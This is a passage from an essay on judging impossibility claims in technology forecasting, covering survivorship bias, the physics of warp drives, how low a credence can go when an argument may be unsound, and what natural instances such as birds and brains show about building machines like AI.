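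We can learn little from these studies about how often forecasters are wrong when they say something will never happen, because the studies mostly scored things that forecasters expected to happen. Heinlein made some negative predictions, such as that there would be no time travel, but Karnofsky thought that one too obvious to count for much. The nearest evidence in Luu's review is the betting record of the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. But Caplan chooses which claims to bet against, and his bets have deadlines, so a win can show that something didn't happen by a given date but not that it can never happen.

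Muehlhauser gave his impression of both mistakes in an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but expect things too soon. He had read many old predictions but had not counted them systematically. Where nobody yet knew whether a technology was feasible, he went by which way informed opinion was moving, so he treated human-level AI as a case where the sceptics seemed to be turning out wrong. This may have been a reasonable guess, but it means his impression isn't independent evidence about AI.

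Recent AI forecasts, by contrast, may have underestimated the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Nobody can check either survey's forecast until such machines exist, but respondents to the first survey had apparently expected slower progress than they went on to see.

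### Which forecasts people remember

People who argue that experts are too quick to call things impossible usually cite anecdotes. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, an account of the economist Nathan Rosenberg's work, retells one in which the telegraph company Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Western Union misjudged what the telephone was worth, but it had not claimed that telephones could not work.

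Correct negative forecasts tend to get little attention. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, mention two by Allyn-Feuer. In 2013 he wrote that the proposed design for the Hyperloop, a train on air bearings in a vacuum tube, would not work, and every company that tried it later abandoned the main elements. Several manufacturers had promised cars that could drive themselves without supervision in most conditions by 2021, and in 2016 he correctly predicted that such cars would not be on sale, or close to it, by then. He chose these examples himself and says that other predictions of his did less well, but few people would know about these two if he had not listed them.

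Stories about past forecasts can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose experts call 1,000 proposals unworkable and are right about 950 of them. Later writers retell 20 of the 50 mistakes and one of the 950 correct verdicts. Their readers then know 21 stories, and the experts were wrong in 20 of them, despite being right 95% of the time overall.

*Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. It affects lists of great inventions that people once dismissed. Such a list can show that many successful inventions met with doubt, but we would also need the failures to find out how often doubted inventions succeed. Forecasters' lists of their own successes have the same problem. Kiplinger's *Our Greatest Tech Forecasts of the Last 90 Years* includes a 1993 forecast of cable television with up to 500 channels, but a list of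 greatest forecasts leaves out the bad ones. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can look like a great forecaster by mentioning only the 20.

### The missing comparison

Arguments from nature may have the same bias, since people often mention birds and aeroplanes but seldom mention hibernation. Bears and ground squirrels hibernate, so Kahn and Wiener's two forecasts of human hibernation had a clear natural instance. Albright's judges put both among the four worst of the 100 forecasts. Two forecasts are little evidence, and humans may still hibernate one day, but they show that a natural instance doesn't guarantee success by a given date.

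Nobody appears to have published a dataset comparing technologies that had an example in nature with those that had none. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, including its method, subject and time frame, but not whether the technology had an example in nature.

*Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of inventions that people had long expected, which illustrates what the comparison would involve. People built flying machines and submarines, which have counterparts in nature in birds and fish. Nobody has achieved teleportation or communication with the dead, which have no known counterparts. But steam engines and telephones worked despite having no obvious counterparts. Immortality is hard to classify, because the hydra, a tiny freshwater animal, hardly seems to age but is very different from a human.

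Davidson suggested collecting predictions from 1850 to 1920. A better dataset could extend that collection by taking every proposal from a fixed set of sources, such as all the issues of several engineering magazines, so that it included forgotten failures. It would record each proposal's original wording and date, how much effort people then put into it, and whether and when it worked. Without the record of effort, a machine that nobody tried to build would look the same as one that people tried and failed to build.

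It would also have to record whether people knew of a natural instance *at the time*. Physicists built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, but scientists did not discover until 1972 that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago. Someone classifying reactors today could easily assume, wrongly, that their builders knew of this example. Another entry would record how closely nature's version matched the proposal, since a bird carries only itself and an airliner carries hundreds of passengers.

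A researcher could use those records to estimate the likelihood ratio for a natural instance. If 30% of the proposals that succeeded had one, compared with 10% of those that failed despite serious effort, then a natural instance would multiply the odds of success by three. Some of that effect would come from ruling out machines that physics forbids. To find out whether a natural instance is also evidence that people can build the technology, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison using only proposals that already seemed consistent with known physics.

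## Judging claims of physical impossibility: faster-than-light travel

People call proposals impossible for very different reasons, so it helps to sort proposals by what stands in their way.

One end of the scale holds machines that a well-tested law forbids. A perpetual motion machine, in the usual sense, would give out more energy than it takes in. This would break the law of conservation of energy, which physicists have checked in engines, chemical reactions and particle collisions. The middle holds technologies that known laws permit but for which nobody has a mechanism, such as cryonics. No known law forbids repairing a frozen brain if it still holds the information behind the person's memories and character, but nobody can describe the repair in working detail. The other end holds technologies that have a known mechanism but haven't been built, such as a rail tunnel under the Bering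 Strait.

Where faster-than-light travel falls on this scale depends on the design. Pushing a ship through space faster than light would violate a well-tested law. Bending space around the ship is closer to the middle, because the equations allow it but it seems to require a kind of matter that nobody knows how to make in quantity.

### The light barrier

In special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of motion, an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has an energy of *mc*² / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light, the object has 2.3 times its energy at rest. At 99% it has 7 times, and at 99.99% it has 71 times. The energy grows without limit as the object approaches *c*, so no amount of fuel is enough to reach that speed. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, gives protons about 7,000 times their rest energy, and they still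 travel slightly slower than light.

A traveller can cross huge distances in a short time by their own clock without exceeding the speed of light. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) cites a calculation by the physicist Edwin McMillan in which a steadily accelerating ship covers 1.2 billion light-years in 21 years of ship time. More than a billion years would pass on Earth. Faster-than-light travel is therefore best defined by the clocks of those who stay behind. A ship travels faster than light if it goes to a place at distance *D* and returns in less than 2*D*/*c*, as measured at home.

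### Alcubierre's bubble

In general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, space can stretch and bend, and the light barrier applies only locally. Nothing can overtake a light ray passing beside it, but the distance between two widely separated objects can grow faster than light travels. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, took his idea from the very early universe, when expansion probably separated regions this quickly. He proposed surrounding a ship with a bubble of distorted space, in which space contracts in front of the ship and expands behind it.

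He described the bubble with a metric, a formula for the separation *ds* between two nearby events:

*ds*² = −*dt*² + (*dx* − *v f dt*)² + *dy*² + *dz*²

Here *dt* is the difference in time between the events, *dx*, *dy* and *dz* are the differences in position, and the speed of light is 1. The bubble moves at speed *v*, and *f* is 1 inside the bubble and drops to 0 across its wall, so the formula far from the bubble is the ordinary one for empty space. A ship at the centre moves with the bubble, so *dx* = *v dt* and the bracket is 0, which leaves *ds*² = −*dt*². The minus sign means that the ship never outruns light locally, however large *v* is. The equation also means that the ship's clock agrees with clocks at home.

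If the bubble speeds up for half the journey and slows down for the other half, the trip takes about 2√(*D*/*a*), where *D* is the distance and *a* is the bubble's acceleration. To reach a star 4.4 light-years away in one year, the bubble would have to accelerate at about 17 times Earth's gravity and reach nearly nine times the speed of light. The passengers would float, because a ship at the bubble's centre is in free fall throughout.

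Alcubierre chose how space would bend, then used Einstein's equations to find what matter that would need. Physicists usually start with the matter and calculate the bending. Almost any smooth geometry satisfies the equations if the matter can have any properties, so the claim that the warp drive "solves Einstein's equations" means little until someone shows that the required matter can exist. The expansion of the early universe doesn't settle this either, because it happened everywhere and didn't carry anything to a chosen destination.

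### Why the bubble needs negative energy

The *weak energy condition* states that every observer moving slower than light, at every point, measures an energy density of zero or more. Ordinary matter obeys it. Alcubierre calculated what observers floating freely through his bubble would measure:

energy density = −(1/8π) × (*v*²*ρ*² / 4*r*²) × (*df*/*dr*)²

In this formula, *r* is the distance from the bubble's centre, *ρ* is the distance from the line of travel, and *df*/*dr* is how steeply *f* changes. Everything after the minus sign is a square or a ratio of squares, so the density can never be positive. It is zero where *f* is constant, and negative in the bubble's wall, mostly in a ring around the ship. A bubble slower than light also needs negative energy, so the requirement comes from this way of bending space. A bubble at a tenth of the speed needs a hundredth as much.

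The weak energy condition is a generalisation about familiar matter, and quantum effects are known to violate it. Alcubierre's example was the Casimir effect, in which the space between two metal plates very close together can have a lower energy than empty space. He therefore thought the need for negative energy did not necessarily rule the drive out. However, the known sources produce only tiny amounts of negative energy.

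Pfenning and Ford (1997), in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"*, used a *quantum inequality*, a limit that quantum theory places on the negative energy an observer can meet over a given time. Halving the time permits 16 times the negative energy density. They applied this limit to an observer crossing the bubble's wall and found that a bubble moving at about the speed of light could have a wall no thicker than about 100 Planck lengths. A Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than a proton.

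Thin walls make the total worse. For a bubble of radius *R* with walls of thickness *Δ*, in units where the speed of light and the strength of gravity are both 1, the total is:

*E* = −(*v*²/12) × (*R*²/*Δ* + *Δ*/12)

Halving the thickness of a warp bubble's thin wall roughly doubles the negative energy the bubble needs. Pfenning and Ford calculated that a bubble with a radius of 100 metres would need negative energy equivalent to roughly ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. A wall one metre thick would reduce this to a fraction of the Sun's mass, but the quantum inequality rules out walls that thick.

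The estimate approximates curved space as flat, because the inequality it uses holds in flat space. The approximation works only over times short enough for the curvature not to matter, which the estimate takes to be a tenth of the scale on which space curves. If the right fraction were a hundredth, the bubble's walls could be 100 times thicker. The conclusion for this design still looks secure, because the bubble would need about 100 million times the mass of the visible universe even then.

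Van Den Broeck (1999), in *A 'warp drive' with more reasonable total energy requirements*, reduced the total energy by changing the design. The proposed bubble has an outer surface with a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres but contains a pocket 200 metres across, which is possible because curved space can hold far more volume than flat space with the same outer surface. According to dos Santos Pereira (2025), in *The Warp Drive*, a thesis that surveys the field, the new total was a few times the mass of the Sun, smaller than Pfenning and Ford's figure by a factor of about 10³². The design is still wildly impractical. *On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles* describes its energy densities as unreasonably large, and some of its structure is only a few orders of magnitude above the Planck length. But it showed, within two years, that the 1997 total was not a limit on warp drives in general.

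### Creating and steering the bubble

Alcubierre supposed that the bubble appears around a waiting ship. The crew could not create a faster-than-light bubble themselves, steer it or switch it off, because their signals can't reach the whole of its front wall. In his metric, light sent forwards from the ship moves at speed *vf* + 1 as seen from home, while the bubble moves at *v*. If the bubble is travelling at twice the speed of light, the light stops advancing through the bubble where *f* has fallen to a half, and the crew can't affect anything beyond that point.

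Someone could perhaps prepare the route in advance, but they would first have to travel it slower than light. The physicist Serguei Krasnikov proposed a version of this in which a ship alters space along its outward path to form a tube. As dos Santos Pereira explains, the tube can't shorten the one-way trip to a distant star, but it can make the round trip as short as we like by Earth's clocks. Allen Everett and Thomas Roman found that the tube would also need thin layers of negative energy.

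The bubble might also destroy itself. Barzegar and colleagues cite a calculation by Stefano Finazzi and others in which quantum radiation builds up at one edge of the bubble. The radiation's energy density grows exponentially and would probably break the bubble apart. The calculation applies quantum theory to a fixed background of curved space. This is the best available method, but physicists have no established quantum theory of gravity yet to check the result against.

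### The link to time travel

*Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) explains that a person could visit their own past using two warp bubbles, but not with only one. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of two events if light couldn't travel from one to the other in time. So if something travels faster than light according to one observer, it arrives before it leaves according to another.

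Shoshany and Snodgrass (2023), in *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves*, turned this argument into an explicit metric with two warp drives. Their traveller leaves home at speed *v* for a time *T*, joins a station that is moving away from home at speed *u*, and returns at speed *v* relative to the station. Measured from departure, the time of return is:

*T* × (2*v* − *u*(1 + *v*²)) / (*v* − *u*)

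The result is negative whenever *u* is greater than 2*v*/(1 + *v*²). If the drive travels at four times the speed of light, this happens when the station recedes at more than 47% of the speed of light. At 60%, a traveller whose outward trip takes a year gets home nearly eight months before leaving. Earlier versions of the argument needed rockets to join the station, but Shoshany and Snodgrass designed drives that deliver a freely falling passenger at the right speed.

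Many physicists see the link to time travel as a reason to doubt warp drives. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of nature prevent time machines, but nobody has proved it. Even without a proof, someone who gives time travel a one-in-a-million chance of being physically possible can't consistently give a one-in-a-hundred chance to warp drives that work equally well from any starting speed. They could give that chance to drives that work only relative to one special state of motion, but such drives would break the very well-tested principle that the laws of physics are the same at every steady speed.

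### Claims to have avoided negative energy

In 2020 the physicist Erik Lentz proposed a warp drive that he said needed only positive energy, which an ordinary plasma (a gas of charged particles) could supply. His proposal seemed to contradict a theorem by Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser, who had shown that a broad class of warp drives must break the weak energy condition, the requirement that no observer measures a negative energy density.

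Celmaster and Rubin (2025), in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*, recalculated the energy and found regions where it was negative. They traced the disagreement partly to a sign error, which arose because the function Lentz used to build his drive did not solve his own equation. The corrected version they tried also had negative energy in places. Lentz had not published a formula for one ingredient, so they reconstructed it from his description and a picture, but their plots closely matched his, and varying the details did not change the conclusion.

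Even a correct version of Lentz's calculation would not have been enough to establish the weak energy condition, because he considered one family of observers and the condition has to hold for all of them. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (Le, 2026) shows that, in a recent design by José Rodal, checking only that family misses about 73% of the sampled violations in the bubble's wall. Le also tested the null energy condition, a weaker requirement that uses the paths of light rays, and established violations in the walls of all four designs he compared, including Alcubierre's and Van Den Broeck's.

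These results don't cover every possible design. The theorem of Santiago and her colleagues applies to drives in which space is flat at each moment, clocks run at a standard rate, and the distortion fades quickly enough with distance. Shoshany and Snodgrass allowed the clock rate to vary and still found negative energy. But their proof never used the fact that the metric described a warp drive, so they concluded that the negative energy came from the class of metrics and not from faster-than-light travel. A theorem by Ken Olum does link negative energy directly to faster-than-light travel, but Shoshany and Snodgrass replied that it defines a faster-than-light path as one that is faster than all its neighbours, whereas the flat interior of a warp bubble contains many equally fast paths.

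At least one proposal falls outside the class. Huey (2023), in *Membrane Models as a Means of Propulsion in General Relativity*, joined different regions of space along thin membranes and obtained a faster-than-light model that satisfies the weak energy condition everywhere. The membranes are not confined to a finite region, and Huey did not consider quantum effects or stability. The model is far from a workable vehicle, but it shows why refuting one design, or even a whole class, does not refute all designs.

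Barzegar and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that many designers have never shown that any consistent form of matter would behave as their geometry requires, which would be a problem even if all the energy were positive. Dos Santos Pereira thinks some fluids with positive density might work, although one of his solutions requires the function that shapes the bubble to take complex values (involving the square root of −1), which is hard to interpret physically. The pessimists have the better case at present because, after three decades of attempts, nobody has described a finite faster-than-light bubble made from matter known to exist.

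### How low the credence may go

A physicist with an argument that faster-than-light travel is impossible might want to give it a credence of exactly zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is a mistake. They were writing about the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any claim. An argument gives the probability of something only on the assumption that the argument is sound, and we also have to allow for the chance that it isn't:

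P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

Let X be the claim that the laws of nature permit faster-than-light travel. Suppose that X has no chance if the impossibility argument is sound, that the argument has a 0.999 chance of being sound, and that X would have a 0.01 chance if it were unsound. These inputs are invented. The credence is then:

0 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

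This figure comes entirely from the second term, so making the argument's conclusion more extreme can't push the credence any lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A calculation can produce such a number, but it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of having made no mistake.

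Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate roughly how often arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common, since many never lead to a retraction. The rate may be lower in physics, and it should be much lower for arguments that thousands of people have checked.

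They also separate mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. Lentz's sign error was a calculation mistake. Someone who used Pfenning and Ford's total to rule out Van Den Broeck's bubble would be using the wrong model. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how a theory can fail. In the nineteenth century, he calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity existed. The true age is about 4.5 billion years.

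Independent arguments can push the credence lower. If a second argument against X has a 1% chance of being unsound, independently of the first, the chance that both are unsound is 0.001 × 0.01. If X would still have a 1% chance in that case, the credence falls to 1 in 10 million. The objections to warp drives lower the credence less than the same number of independent arguments would, because nearly all of them rely on general relativity and could fail together.

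The probability of an outcome if the argument against it is unsound is the hardest input to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for accelerator disasters. For faster-than-light travel it should probably be small, because a flaw in the case against warp drives would not by itself make one work.

### Clarke's warning and the record of tested laws

Arthur C. Clarke would have put the chance of an unsound argument much higher. His "Hazards of Prophecy" essays, in the 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, collect confident claims of impossibility that turned out wrong. He proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

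One of Clarke's best examples is A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who argued in 1926 that nothing could be shot to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so he concluded that the explosive couldn't lift even itself. Clarke pointed out that the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket can burn many kilograms of fuel near the Earth to send one kilogram away, and kerosene with liquid oxygen also holds more energy per gram than nitroglycerine. Bickerton was right about the physics of energy, but he had ruled out only flights in which the fuel must escape too.

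The usual reply to Clarke is that the conservation laws behind the firmest impossibility claims have survived severe tests. In the 1920s, some radioactive decays seemed to lose energy, and Niels Bohr considered the possibility that energy was not conserved in them. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle carried the energy away, and experimenters detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, and no working machine has appeared since.

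Some conservation laws have turned out not to hold everywhere. Physicists long assumed that the laws of physics were the same for left and right, a principle called conservation of parity. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes beta decay, and within months Chien-Shiung Wu's team found that parity is not conserved there. So it matters whether anyone has tested a law under the conditions the proposed machine would use.

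Clarke chose his examples because they were mistakes, so, as with other lists of famous bad forecasts, we can't use them to estimate how often scientists are wrong about impossibility. They do suggest where the errors occur. Bickerton started from a sound law but went wrong in applying it to a particular machine. Critics of a perpetual motion machine can't make that mistake, because the law applies to the machine's total output, whatever its wheels and magnets do.

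Warp drives deserve a higher credence than perpetual motion because the case against them relies on generalisations about matter that already fail in quantum physics, theorems that cover only some designs, and conditions that nobody has tested. One might give that case a 10% chance of being unsound, and faster-than-light travel a 1% chance of being possible if so, for an overall chance of 1 in 1,000. For perpetual motion, 1 in a million and 1 in a thousand would be more reasonable, for an overall chance of 1 in a billion. These numbers are also invented, and they cover only whether physics permits the machine. If people had a 1% chance of being able to build a warp drive that physics permitted, the 1 in 1,000 would fall to 1 in 100,000, and that still leaves out whether they would succeed by 2100.

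## What a natural instance proves and how far it should move a credence

Suppose astronomers found an object that regularly travelled to a distant star and back in less time than light would take. Someone using the invented numbers above would have given warp drives a 1 in 1,000 chance of being physically possible and, if they were possible, a 1% chance that people could build one. The discovery would raise the first figure almost to 1 but change the second much less, because nobody would yet know how the object worked or whether people could copy it. Their credence that people could build a warp drive would rise a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, but would still be low.

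Birds fly and brains think, and people cite them as evidence that a proposed machine could work. How much this evidence should raise their confidence depends on what they doubted beforehand.

### From nature to a machine

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The capacity occurs in nature.
2. Whatever occurs in nature is physically possible.
3. Some system that people could build would also have the capacity.
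4. People will find that system, and be able to afford it, by the date in question.

Anything that occurs in nature is possible by definition, so observing a capacity in nature shows that it is possible, unless the observation is mistaken. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, but the main cause turned out to be a badly connected optical cable. Nobody doubts that birds fly, so they prove that heavier-than-air flight is physically possible.

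The existence of birds doesn't settle whether people can build a flying machine. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." In the same passage, which Beaty (1999) transcribed in *Re: Newcomb's paper*, he explains that a flying machine must lift about 150 pounds of pilot on top of everything a bird lifts. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the article, gives a more general reason, which is that if we enlarge a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length. Doubling every dimension makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. A shape that flies at the size of a pigeon may therefore fail at the size of a carriage.

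The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later, and writers have mocked Newcomb ever since, but he was right that the bird was not a proof. He misjudged what engineers could do. Beaty recalled an analysis that mainly blamed his failure to foresee how light petrol engines would become for their power. Newcomb also had not claimed that the laws of nature ruled out flight. In a line from the same article, quoted on Todayinsci, a collection of science quotations, he thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry them between continents faster than any bird.

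Showing that people could build a system with the capacity requires evidence about materials, power sources, and which features of the natural version produce that capacity. Showing that they will build it by some date requires evidence about how long similar projects take and how much effort and money this one will get. Gold shows how the argument can fail at the last step. Colliding stars make gold, and physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have turned minute amounts of lead into it, but at a cost far above the price of gold.

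Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, make a similar point about the argument that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did. Anyone who makes this argument must assume that engineers are good at solving problems evolution has solved, and needs separate evidence for that assumption. They add that someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the argument, since such engineers could solve even problems that would be extremely hard for evolution.

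### Upper bounds and working examples

A natural instance also sets an upper limit on the minimum energy, mass and time that a capacity requires. An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts, and takes about two decades to grow and learn, so no law of nature requires more than that for human-level intelligence. But this limit applies to the best design that physics permits, and engineers usually start with much worse ones. The first machine with human-level intelligence could use a million times as much power as a brain without contradicting the limit.

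In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford, tried to turn a bound of this kind into a target. He estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching one person's vision would have taken 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a computer could skip parts of an image that didn't matter. At half a million dollars each, they would have cost $50 billion.

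Such an estimate may cover little of the problem, as a reader of an earlier version of the paper showed. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is among the computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who probably wrote it. By Moravec's figures, the eye handles ten images a second, and a single PDP-10 could do the operations for one image in 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If lack of speed had been the only obstacle, he should have been able to show a program that understood one picture as well as a person does, however slowly. He had no such program, because nobody knew which operations to run. This seems a decisive objection to treating the bound as a measure of the whole task, although McCarthy agreed that a million times more computing power might well be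 part of the shortest route to AI.

Some bounds are too loose to help. Nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom allowed for a billion years of evolution. They estimated that replaying the work of all the animals' neurons over that period within one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could surely skip much of what evolution did, but they thought the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Even 10⁴⁴ is an upper bound only if evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky.

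A tighter bound can suggest a date, but not reliably. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a debate in which one person expects flight soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. An opponent replies that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so there is no reason to think engineers will work out the remaining details quickly. The historical data supported the prediction based on engines, but this is one case, and the writer chose it knowing the outcome. Moravec used the same method for AI. He guessed that computers could close the gap in ten years and expected a means of reaching human equivalence perhaps by the next decade, which was far too early. Computers also improved more slowly than he expected, so his error doesn't refute the link between matching nature's hardware and matching its abilities.

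Researchers can also take a natural instance apart and measure it. By the 1970s, as Moravec noted, biologists had tentative wiring diagrams for the part of a locust's nervous system that controls its flight. People can also use a natural instance to spot bad theories before they understand how it works. For example, a formula derived from Newton's mechanics greatly underestimated the lift on a slightly tilted plate. It implied that wings had to be impractically large, but gliding gulls were a good reason to doubt it.

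### Whether the difference is one of kind

Moravec thought that a natural instance of a technology shows much more than that physics allows it. He saw evolution and technology as searches by trial and error, in which natural selection or people keep what works and combine successful parts into larger ones. Technology searches much faster, because people can predict the results of simple changes and share what they learn. He reasoned that if a device were too hard for our technology to design, we shouldn't expect to find it in the living world either. So designing something as good as what evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. The examples of intelligence in nature, he said, should give us great confidence of achieving it on a normal technological timescale.

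If this is right, a machine with an evolved counterpart differs from a warp drive, because the counterpart is evidence both that physics allows the machine and that people could build it. The counterpart must have evolved, since nobody takes the existence of neutron stars as a sign that people could make one. Moravec's inference depends on a natural process that resembles design, and it is only as strong as the resemblance. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and people searching faster and in smaller numbers may not find the same solutions. The argument is a reason to raise the estimated chance that people can build the machine, but it doesn't justify his "great confidence" about when they will.

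The lack of a natural instance is usually weak evidence against a machine. People built railways, for example, even though no animal runs on rails. In the comments on Moravec's paper, McCarthy pointed out that evolution could not reach some possible designs. Evolution can't easily produce a device that is useless until it is finished, while an engineer can leave a half-built engine on a bench for years.

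Critics of the comparison between brains and AI object that a thing's existence doesn't show that it could have come about in any other way. They are right as a matter of logic, since the existence of a thousand-year-old oak doesn't show that anyone could produce one in ten years. The more a proposed machine differs from the natural version in materials, size and method of construction, the less the natural version shows about it. An atom-by-atom copy of a bird would fly, but nobody knows how to make one, and the machines people can make have little in common with it.

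A machine can have the same capacity as a natural system without duplicating its exact behaviour. An aeroplane can fly without following the path of any particular bird. Some critics also argue that the existence of a brain can't show that a computer could reproduce it, because a computer can't perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. The tiniest error in the starting position soon grows until the simulation and the real pendulum move quite differently. But someone who wants a device that swings chaotically can build another double pendulum, even though its path will differ from the first one's. The objection shows that a natural instance can't prove that another system would have the same capacity, but it leaves open how probable that is.

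The physicist David Deutsch holds a view that would make natural instances much less important. He claims that for any physical change someone might want to bring about in a given time with given resources, either the laws of nature forbid it or people can achieve it "given the right knowledge" (excerpted in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on his 2011 book). Deutsch argues that there is no third category, because if some change remained out of reach whatever people knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and some law would explain it.

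In a passage on nuclear fusion quoted in *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says that a simple fusion reactor is beyond our technology, but physicists are confident that no law forbids it, so it can only be a matter of knowing how. He could have pointed to the Sun as an example from nature, but the physicists' confidence was enough for his purpose. Similarly, a person who already believes that physics permits a thinking machine learns little from the brain about whether one is possible.

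*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay sympathetic to Deutsch's ideas, considers the objection that his claim is a tautology, since it seems to say only that we can solve a problem if we know how. The essay replies that Deutsch is really claiming that only the laws of physics can stop us from getting the knowledge. That claim is substantial and may be true, but it is of limited use for forecasting. The essay itself says that success is not guaranteed. On Deutsch's view, a machine that will take ten thousand years to work out counts as achievable, but it affects a forecast for 2100 almost exactly as an impossible one would.

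Natural instances also still have value on Deutsch's view. Someone who accepts it still has to find out which machines the laws of physics forbid, and where physicists are unsure, a natural instance would settle the question at once. So the disagreement over whether a natural instance makes a difference of kind or of degree is partly about how much doubt there was to remove, which we can quantify.

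### The forecast with and without impossibility

In an example from Davidson, the formula given earlier gives a technology with a first-trial probability of 1/100 an 8.9% chance of success in the next 16 years, after 64 years of failure. The formula assumes that people will eventually succeed if they keep trying. Davidson relaxed this assumption by giving some weight to the hypothesis that the technology is impossible, then updating that weight with Bayes' rule.

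Suppose the initial weight on impossibility is 20%. If the technology is impossible, 64 failures are certain. If it is possible, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 99/100 × 100/101 × … × 162/163, which cancels to 99/163, or about 61%. The new weight on impossibility is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) = 0.29

That leaves a 71% probability that the technology is possible. Multiplying 8.9% by 71% gives 6.3%, so a fairly serious doubt about whether the machine can exist lowers the forecast by less than a third.

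Now suppose someone starts with a weight of 99.9% on impossibility, as they might for a warp drive. After the same 64 failures, their weight on the technology being possible is only about 0.06%, and their forecast is 0.005%, or about 1 in 18,000.

The next table adds an optimist who starts with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2.

| First-trial probability | Initial weight on impossibility | Weight after 64 failures | Chance in the next 16 years |
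|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0% | 0% | 8.9% |
| 1/100 | 20% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/100 | 99.9% | 99.94% | 0.005% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 94% | 1.1% |

In the last row, the person who expected the work to be easiest ends up with a much lower forecast than the person who expected it to take a century. This is because the optimist thought 64 straight failures had only a 1 in 65 chance of happening if the technology was possible. After those failures, the optimist's probability that it is impossible rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/65), or 94%. Multiplying the remaining 6% by the 20% forecast gives 1.1%. Davidson noticed the same pattern at less extreme values. With 20% on impossibility, the forecast is 7.9% for a first-trial probability of 1/50 but only 5.9% for 1/10. He thought such large swings towards impossibility were implausible for AI and treated them as a reason to prefer low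 first-trial probabilities.

Suppose someone now discovers a natural instance that rules out the impossibility hypothesis. If the hypothesis had a weight of *w* just before the discovery, the forecast is multiplied by 1/(1 − *w*), so the factor is larger for people who gave impossibility more weight. The person who had 29% on impossibility multiplies their forecast by 1.4, from 6.3% back to 8.9%. The optimist with 94% multiplies theirs by 17, and the person with 99.94% by more than 1,600.

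The optimist's case also shows why a natural instance can matter more as time goes on. Before any attempts, the optimist gave impossibility a 20% chance, so ruling it out would have multiplied the forecast by only 1.25. After decades of failure, people who know of no natural instance may reasonably start to wonder whether the technology is possible. A natural instance settles that question, so the failures have to be due to the difficulty of the work.

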